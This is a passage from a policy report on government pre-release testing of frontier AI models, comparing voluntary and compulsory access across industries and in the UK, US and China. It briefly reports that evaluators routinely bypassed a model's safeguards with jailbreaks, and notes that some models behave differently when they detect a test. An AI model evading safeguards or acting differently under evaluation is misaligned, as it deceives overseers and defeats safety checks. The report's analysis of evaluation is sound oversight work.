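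Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined what makes firms keep such promises by studying American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had taken up an EPA offer of lower penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had signed up without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were much less likely to follow through.

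This is probably the most useful of the industry studies for AI, because it separates close surveillance from threats, which people often lump together as "compulsion". Close surveillance helped voluntary commitments, whereas facilities that signed up under threat had weaker ones. However, the facilities were not assigned at random, and some that signed up under threat may have been less committed to begin with. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

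### Inspections at random

Studies of inspections usually have a selection problem. Inspectors tend to visit after accidents, so inspected firms look dangerous. Injuries then often return to normal on their own, which makes the inspections look effective. California avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by randomly selecting some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no loss of jobs or sales, and inspected firms were no more likely to close. The injury figures came from insurance claims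 because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after a visit.

A larger study of federal inspections found a smaller effect. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the same three researchers studied 13,251 workplaces that entered a lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Being selected reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, or 4% among the workplaces that inspectors reached. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a 9% reduction over five years for each inspection. This measure differs from the one the researchers had specified in advance, and inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces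 that lost the lottery, which complicates the comparison. The researchers also calculated that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

These trials show that a compulsory visit can do some good compared with no visit, but not that it works better than one the firm has invited. The second comparison is closer to the choice governments face with AI.

In testimony to Congress in 2012, Levine explained why voluntary programmes are so hard to judge. The federal safety agency had one for firms with injury rates below their industry's average, and it cited members' low injury rates as a success. Levine asked Congress to imagine 100 average firms adopting the programme's methods, and to suppose that the methods have no effect. After two years some firms have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members then have a low injury rate and a record of improvement,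 even though the programme did nothing. AI testing has a similar problem. If the developers who agree to tests already take the most care, their good results are weak evidence of what the tests achieved or of how safe other developers are.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution must have a yearly environmental audit, and they used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned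 more for accurate work.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when about 59% did. Many reported readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. The reforms were introduced together, so the separate effects of the central fund and the repeat measurements are unknown. All the audits in the study were compulsory, including the ones that auditors falsified. A law that requires independent testing of AI models but lets developers hire the testers could easily lead to falsified reports too.

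### Candour in banking and aviation

American bank examiners have some of the broadest access of any government inspectors. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most insured banks every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks in good condition. Examiners can see any record they ask for, and at the largest banks some work on the premises all year. In return, the process is secret. The bank may not publish its rating, and since 2006 it has been able to give examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. These protections let a bank show examiners a problem without giving evidence to customers who might sue.

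Secrecy makes it easier for a bank to be frank with its supervisors, but it also keeps outsiders from seeing whether the supervisors act on what they learn. Examiners had full access to Silicon Valley Bank and knew about many of its problems. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. In its own review the following month, the Federal Reserve blamed both the bank's managers and supervisors who had been slow to act.

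Aviation regulators protect people who report safety problems. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975. Because the FAA also punishes pilots, it soon handed the scheme to NASA, the space agency, which has no power over them.

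NASA removes names from aviation safety reports before sharing them. The FAA may not use the reports as evidence against the people who filed them, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will normally waive the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. The scheme has collected more than two million reports, though nobody knows what share of incidents that represents.

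Pilots report their small mistakes voluntarily, but aviation regulation still relies on compulsion. Airlines need a certificate to fly, FAA inspectors can examine them at any time, and operators must report accidents.

Compulsion did not guarantee candour either. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA could refuse approval, but it depended on Boeing's staff to explain what the software did. An AI evaluator who needs a developer's engineers to explain the safeguards is in a similar position.

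### What carries over to AI developers

AI regulators have one clear advantage in that they have few firms to watch. In this respect, AI is much closer to nuclear power than to chemicals. According to Scholz, the federal workplace-safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, whereas the food-storage division of the US Food and Drug Administration, which had a more cooperative reputation, had one for every 77. Government AI institutes deal with only a handful of frontier developers, so they can get to know each of them well.

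Frequent releases should also encourage cooperation. If a developer releases a model every four months and each release counts as a round of Scholz's game, a yearly *w* of 0.8 becomes about 0.93 per round. With the payoffs from the pollution example, the developer cooperates as long as it sees at least a 54% chance that the same institute will test its next model on the same terms. The exact figure means little because the payoffs come from another industry, but the calculation suggests that doubt about the institute's future threatens cooperation more than corporate impatience does. CAISI is already the second American institute in the role, and it has no permanent legal standing. A statute could help simply by assuring developers that the evaluators will still be there next year.

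The separation between NASA and the FAA also has a rough parallel in AI evaluation. AISI and CAISI cannot fine anybody, so an engineer who tells them about a weak safeguard risks less than one who tells a regulator. The European Commission's AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the law, which makes it closer to the FAA of 1975. A legislature that wants candour could keep the testers apart from the officials who impose penalties, or protect developers who promptly report their own mistakes. That protection would need to exclude deliberate concealment, as the aviation scheme excludes crimes.

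The warning from Gujarat applies more to private auditors than to government institutes, whose staff do not depend on fees from developers. But an institute that tests by agreement needs the developer's consent to test the next model, which gives it some reason to soften a bad report, much as the Gujarat auditors had reason to please the plants that hired them. A legal power to compel access would reduce that pressure.

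Other lessons from these industries apply poorly to AI. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit for how much help a model may give an attacker, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. An evaluator may therefore find out late, or never, that a developer held something back. In Scholz's model, this delay lengthens the rounds and weakens cooperation. Rules for AI also become outdated faster. A yearly bank examination makes sense because a bank's loans change slowly, but a frontier developer may replace its best model more than once in that time.

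The small number of firms has drawbacks as well. Scholz points out that a well-organised industry facing a dedicated regulator can bargain jointly for a lower standard, which is easier for five companies than for 1,500. A foreign developer can also keep its model out of a country, an option a chemical plant does not have. And nobody will be able to run a trial like California's, which needed 818 workplaces to detect a 9% fall in injuries, because AISI assessed just 30 models in three years. Governments will probably have to choose between voluntary and compulsory access without experimental evidence on AI itself.

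The biggest difference is how much harm a single evasion can do. Under tit for tat, the regulator responds to the first evasion only in the next round. In the California example, that means 50 tons of extra pollution, and the regulator can do better the following year. If a developer hides that its model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a penalty at the next release may come too late. For such abilities, a regulator needs a power it can use before the release.

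## Voluntary promises and the first reporting order, 2023 to January 2025

Neither Britain nor the United States had the power to compel access to frontier models when they began arranging tests in 2023. Their leaders asked the companies to cooperate, and the companies agreed in terms so vague that British officials then had to work out what they had been promised. The only compulsory measure of the period, a US executive order of October 2023, required developers to report to the government but did not let officials test their models.

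### What developers promised in 2023

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), each agreed to let a new government task force, which later became AISI, test its latest models before release. In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The two sides had negotiated this wording but not the technical details. A company could arguably have kept the promise by giving officials access on launch day, ahead of other users. The wording also didn't specify which version of a model officials would get, how long they would have it, or whether they could examine its internal workings.

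British officials wanted the model weights. The companies would not consider it, partly because other governments, democratic or not, could then ask for the same. The officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. They also wanted to stop company staff from watching the tests, since a developer that knew the questions could adjust its model to pass. The companies eventually agreed not to log AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

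That agreement meant the testers could not ask directly about a dangerous virus if the question itself was secret, so they asked about a harmless one that called for the same laboratory skills. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed help with the harmless virus could do the same with the dangerous one. This is a reasonable way to measure general skill, but it cannot show whether a model can provide a particular piece of secret information.

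In July 2023 the White House published eight voluntary commitments from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of the eight, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises a government access to a model. Three of them come near the subject:

- The companies would commission internal and external "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its faults. They would draw on independent experts, but the text leaves the choice of experts to the companies.
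- They would "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
- They would limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs required it. This was a precaution against theft, but it also gave a company a ready reason to refuse white-box access to outsiders.

An Associated Press report published by PBS News, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this excluded a new model that only matched GPT-4, and one that was much better at hacking but no better overall. The companies intended to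 keep the commitments until regulations on much the same issues came into force.

The Bletchley summit, which Sunak hosted in November 2023, produced a statement on testing, separate from its general declaration on AI risks. Ten countries and the EU joined the testing statement, as did the leading American developers and the French company Mistral. China signed the general declaration but did not join the testing statement.

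According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Developers accepted responsibility for testing their own models, and governments recognised a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed within their countries. But no developer promised in the statement to hand over a model. The words "developed within their countries" also posed a problem for Britain, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind, although based in London, belongs to an American company. The statement preserved the right of other governments to protect their citizens from critical risks, but gave them no means of examining a foreign model.

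Sunak described the result in stronger terms in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), announcing a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test new models together before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The published statement supports only the claim that everyone present thought pre-release testing was a good idea, although listeners could easily have concluded from the speech that it was now assured.

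### How much access the institutes got

Six months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited press reports that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. AISI gave a more positive account the same month, writing of "real engagement from the leading companies" and confirming that it had tested one frontier model before deployment. The two accounts are compatible. TIME later learned from three people that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch in early 2024, which was probably the test AISI meant.

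The gap does not show that the other companies had decided to keep AISI out. AISI was only months old and still building its tests, and by the end of 2024 it had examined new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. But it could do nothing about the delay. Irving told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with developers and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch.

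The Ada Lovelace Institute also worried about "bait-and-switch", where a developer changes a model after the test, so the results may not apply to the version the public uses. The institute wanted a law giving AISI access to models, training data and documentation, and the power to block unsafe releases. It argued that testing was meaningless without the power to block. That goes too far, since a government can use a warning to prepare its own defences even if it cannot stop the release. The bait-and-switch problem is harder to answer, and it applies equally to compulsory tests unless the law makes the developer preserve the version it supplied and report later changes.

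In October 2024 AISI set out what it needed from developers. In UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the list includes a helpful-only model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and an interface for fine-tuning. AISI also asked for regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers and for their internal results. It had by then sorted its tests into three tiers:

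| Tier | What the evaluators do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored prompts, new attacks and some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing and perhaps trials with human users | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier was meant to trigger the next, so the models that a government most wanted to understand before release would take the longest to evaluate, in the worst case well over a month. AISI tried to save time by writing its tests and draft reports before it received a model. It was also considering doing most of the work on a similar, earlier "proxy" model, although nobody had established how similar the proxy had to be to the final model.

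In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), CAISI's predecessor. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memorandums set up a framework for access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". This was clearer than Sunak's "early or priority access" because it placed some access before release. But the memorandums were not legally binding, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* noted. In October, President Biden instructed US AISI in a national security memorandum to test frontier models, but only if the companies cooperated voluntarily.

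### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British institutes used their new access to test two models together in late 2024. Each ran its own tests, and they compared methods and results. They gave the developer their initial findings before the release and published a report afterwards.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | o1 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
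| Joint report | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Areas tested | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| Version tested | Pre-release version with built-in safeguards | Early version without all the planned safeguards |
| Time available | "A limited period" | "A limited period" |

Neither report gives the number of days. For comparison, miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes METR, a non-profit evaluator, as saying it had access to o1-preview for six days in September 2024. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help, and it has no figure for either joint test.

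The tests in the two reports required only black-box access. Many of them used the model as an agent. The evaluators' software sent the model a task, ran the command it proposed, sent back the result, and repeated this until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Most of the preparation was getting this loop to work. Staff tried the model on practice tasks and fixed prompts and software that were holding it back before running the full set. With o1 they had to do this twice, because the early version handled tools and formatting badly.

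On most tests, the two models performed about as well as models that were already public. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. On a second set, which included 32 private challenges, Claude solved 36% of those at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 29%. Claude was more clearly ahead in AI development. On tasks that involved improving another machine-learning model, it achieved an average of 57% of the best human improvement, against 48% for the best comparison model.

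US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that Claude, without software tools, scored well below human experts on every group of biology questions except one about reading tables. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, so a government that had tested only the model without tools would have underestimated it. UK AISI did not publish its own biology results. It explained in its first-year review that it could not release everything because results often contained sensitive material.

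The safeguard tests produced the most worrying result. The American team defeated Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The British team, which also used private jailbreaks, found that it could routinely do the same. NIST added that these results were consistent with research on other AI systems and that developers may have other defences against misuse.

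OpenAI's o1 showed its clearest advance in hacking. It solved 18 of the 40 public challenges (45%) in at least one of ten attempts, while the best comparison model solved 14. Three of o1's successes, all in cryptography, were challenges that no other model had completed, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Staff from the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, reviewed records of the attempts, bringing expertise that private evaluators could not easily match. NIST's summary gives o1 a success rate of 36% on the British apprentice-level challenges, but the technical report gives 46%, the same as the best comparison model.

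US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version of o1 that used tools better might score higher, and that users with more time would probably find ways to improve the model's performance. The institutes had also spent far less on each task than paying a human to do it would have cost. All three limits make a model look weaker than it is, so a low score on these tests was weak evidence of safety. Both reports state that readers should not treat the findings as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

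The tests showed that two governments could examine an unreleased model together without an obvious leak or a delay to the launch. It is much less clear whether the tests made either model safer. OpenAI's safety report, the *o1 system card* (2024), mentions the institutes' work but omits the results. TIME found that AISI often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings.

### Executive Order 14110

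Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 imposed duties on private companies under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that the government could direct industry during the Korean War.

The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. The company had to report its training plans, who held the weights and how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. Until NIST published testing guidance, the company had to include the results of any tests it had already run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or a model's ability to copy itself.

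The order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough internal connections. A cluster at that threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days at full theoretical speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. Officials could therefore learn about the equipment before a company had trained a reportable model on it.

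The administration began enforcing the reporting duty in January 2024. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). A power to require information could not achieve that by itself, because companies did not yet have a common standard for their tests, and a company that had never tested whether its model could help make a pathogen had no results to report on that question.

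In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports regular. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau if it planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquire a large enough computing cluster within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies.

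This would have given the government earlier notice than the agreements did, because companies would have had to disclose large training runs before starting them. It would have been less useful for learning what a finished model could do. If a developer finished a model just after one quarterly notice and released it a month later, it might lawfully have sent the test results after the release, unless officials had asked for them sooner.

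The rule never took effect. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic outlasted the compulsory measure because it depended on a presidential order, which the next president could revoke without Congress. A statute would have been harder to remove.

### Could a president compel testing under existing law?

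The question returned in May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a review system for frontier models. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, looked for a law that would let the president make developers take part, and concluded that there probably was none. Both work at institutes that generally favour light regulation, and they wanted a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks instead. Their legal argument still deserves attention on its merits. It concerns three parts of the Defense Production Act:

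- Title I lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fulfil them before other orders.
- Title III provides loans, grants and similar incentives to produce critical goods. It pays companies to do things but cannot compel a test.
- Title VII contains a mixture of supporting powers. They include the power to collect information that Biden had used, and protection from antitrust law for certain agreements between companies.

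Ball and Frazier consider Title VII the closest fit in the Act, but still a poor one. They see it as a set of provisions for administering the Act, with an information power meant for finding weak points in the supply chains the country would need in a war. They argue that a general duty to submit models for vetting has too little connection with a specific defence effort, and they conclude that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly" into any part of the Act. They also say Biden's order required AI model testing, but it required companies to report test results, which makes it a weaker precedent than their description suggests. A future president could not cite it as an example of compelled access.

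They briefly dismiss two other laws because applying them would require strained readings that courts would probably reject. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president restrict transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. An American company's release of its own model does not fit that description well. The emergency powers in the Communications Act of 1934 cover radio stations and wire networks, and a language model is neither, even if customers reach it over a network.

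The best case for the president rests on the wording of section 705, the information power in Title VII. Besides obtaining documents, the president may inspect a company's "premises or property" where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. A model stored on a company's servers is plausibly its property. Congress added that the power includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. A government lawyer could therefore argue that officials must inspect frontier models, both because the armed forces rely on them and because models able to find software flaws could threaten power grids. The Commerce Department used part of this reasoning in 2024, when it argued that the government needed to know whether models available for defence work were safe and reliable.

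This argument supports a demand for existing test results, and perhaps a short inspection of a model for a clearly defined defence study. It is weaker for larger demands. Operating a model for several weeks does not obviously count as inspecting property, and an order to build a helpful-only version would make the company create something new. Section 705 does not let officials delay a release while they work. Courts have also become more sceptical of agencies that claim large new powers under old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance, and a permanent testing regime for frontier AI could well count as one.

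A president could instead try to use Title I to place a compulsory order for access to a model as a service. The Commerce Department's regulations generally require a company to accept such an order only for things it normally supplies. That would cover an ordinary customer account, which the government can already buy. Compelling access to an unreleased model with its safeguards removed would be much harder, because the company doesn't sell that to anyone.

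Even if a court accepted the broad reading of section 705, the penalties would give a large developer little reason to comply quickly. A wilful refusal carries a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The prison term might worry an executive more, but prosecutors would first have to secure a conviction, which could take far longer than the few weeks before a release. A president who wanted dependable access before release would need a new statute. Trump did not test the limits of section 705, since Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 kept access voluntary.

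## Compulsory testing in China and lighter powers in South Korea and Japan, 2023 to 2026

China made testing a condition of launching a chatbot while British and American officials were negotiating access company by company. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the state for generative AI services that have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot open to the public. China has required tests before release for longer than any other country. But the tests mainly check for content that the Communist Party forbids, and measure very little of what AISI and CAISI try to measure.

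### Who has to file

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without filing anything. The Measures do not clearly cover a developer that only posts model weights for download.

Companies that build their own model, fine-tune someone else's or run one independently must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. An app that just calls a filed model through an API only has to register with a local office, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, which sells help with filings.

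The legal basis for testing before launch is thin. The article that requires filing refers back to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days *after* launch to file. Yet the law firm Covington (2023) soon told clients that they had to complete the assessment and filing before launch. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, attributes this change to the regulator's practice. Officials kept the old algorithm filing, which is largely a formality, and added a much harder one for generative AI. One lawyer said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

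### From self-assessment to launch

The details have varied by province and over time, but the lawyers' accounts and the national standard together give this sequence:

1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm filing. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* puts this at up to 40 working days.
2. It writes a bank of test questions, runs them on its own model and reports the results in a self-assessment.
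3. It sends the provincial office this report with the questions, its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling training data and its user agreement.
4. It opens test accounts so that officials can try the model before the public does. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this work to other organisations, but did not know which.
5. If officials dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
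6. The CAC accepts the filing and the service can launch.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) sets the numbers for the second step. This national standard took effect in November 2025 and builds on a technical document from early 2024. A company must keep three kinds of question.

| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
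|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all listed risks |
| The model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third set prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. It must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that changes the subject whenever politics comes up should fail. The standard also bars companies from using a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy", and requires at least 96% of the items in a hand-checked sample of 4,000 to be clean.

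These pass marks are averages across all the listed risks, so they offer little protection against any single one. A model that failed every question about one risk and answered the rest perfectly would probably pass both tests. It would score about 97.5% on the first, with the minimum of 50 questions on that risk in a bank of 2,000, and about 96% on the second, with 20 such questions among 500. That may be tolerable if the risk is insults about people's home provinces, but a model that reliably helped with one kind of weapon would be dangerous however well it did on everything else.

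The company also writes its own questions, although officials can ask different ones through their test accounts. Nobody outside the process knows what the officials ask. Lawyers told Bit Wise only that content would be "front and center".

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) regards Chinese AI regulation as lenient and designed to promote growth, and has cited lawyers who say that many firms now only register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, concluded that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. For public chatbots, Sheehan's reading fits the interviews better. Officials get access before launch and can keep a service offline, so in practice they have the power to approve it, whatever the Measures call that power.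 Their access, however, is black-box. The Measures also oblige providers to explain their training data and algorithms during an inspection and to give technical help, but there is no public record of officials using this to examine a model's weights.

### Forbidden content and dangerous capabilities

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons don't have their own categories. An examiner could classify bomb-making instructions as terrorism or harm to health, but no rule requires anyone to measure how much a model would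 help an attacker.

Even with new categories, the Chinese test would measure whether a model refuses, not what it can do. The test applies to the model's raw output, before any outside filter changes it, which is stricter than testing the finished product, but the model keeps its trained refusals. The helpful-only version that AISI and CAISI ask for would fail because it is designed not to refuse.

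By 2026 Chinese officials were clearly worried about dangerous capabilities. In September 2025 the committee that had prepared the filing standard added chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a significant change in the risks covered. A third version followed in September 2026. That month *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, also reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. The minister for state security wrote the same month that American models had brought a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but his first warning was about threats to political and ideological security (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

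Testing for these newer risks is voluntary. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, invites companies to enter their models each year. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes CAICT's 2025 tests of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated two models high risk and nine medium risk, and published most of its results without naming the models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT widened its benchmark in 2026 to include frontier risks. ChinAI also cites Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft the filing standard, as saying that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

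Evaluators in China can compel tests of a chatbot's content, such as whether it insults a national hero, but developers can decline tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a power station. The talk *AI Policy in China* suggests that regulators could extend the existing registry and self-assessments to frontier risks if they became concerned enough. They would have the authority to do so, but probably not the staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both China and the United States, the bodies with power over AI lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that the bodies with this expertise often have no such power.

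The volume of filings makes this worse. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 filed services at the end of 2024. A year later there were 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 apps that had only registered. The CAC accepted 133 filings in September and October, about three per working day. AISI's fullest evaluations take several weeks for one model. The CAC could not test every customer-service bot that thoroughly, so it would have to treat a few frontier models differently. One of the lawyers interviewed in 2024 said the CAC was already considering sorting models by risk because it was struggling to keep up.

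### Effects on developers

There are no reliable figures on delays. Neither the Measures nor the standard sets a deadline for the regulator, and the CAC publishes only successful filings. A company cannot formally fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again, but some may repeat this process for a long time. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the filing. The rest were not necessarily delayed, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned a public launch.

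Apple's experience shows how long a foreign company can wait. It began offering Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024. About two years later, in November 2026, Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) linked to news that a Chinese filing had been extended to Apple's tablets and laptops. The filing rules probably explain only part of the delay, because Apple also needed a Chinese partner to supply a model. Services that depend on foreign infrastructure get a more cautious review, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), partly because they are outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the required content controls.

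Models do change as a result. Repeated fine-tuning is part of the procedure, and the standard makes content safety one of the main measures of quality during training. Bit Wise also suggested that companies might turn towards business customers, or launch abroad first while they waited for a Chinese filing. Companies that skip the process risk removal from app stores, as had happened to several by August 2023. Enforcement has since grown. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules.

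Chinese developers work closely with the regulator even though testing is compulsory. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud all helped draft the standard they have to meet, and officials stay in touch with companies after launch. Chinese firms also do not always hand over what the state asks for. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* says that Alibaba and Tencent refused to give up data on their customers' loans. But the filing involves a test account and many documents, which are a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than its most valuable data.

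The filing system has not stopped Chinese developers from building powerful models. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came close to American models in hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai temporarily withheld the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Z.ai seems to have done this on its own initiative, since the filing standard did not require it.

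### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places duties on developers of frontier models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations that also meet further conditions on how advanced and risky they are. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and monitor safety incidents. They must also send the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which gives the government an information power.

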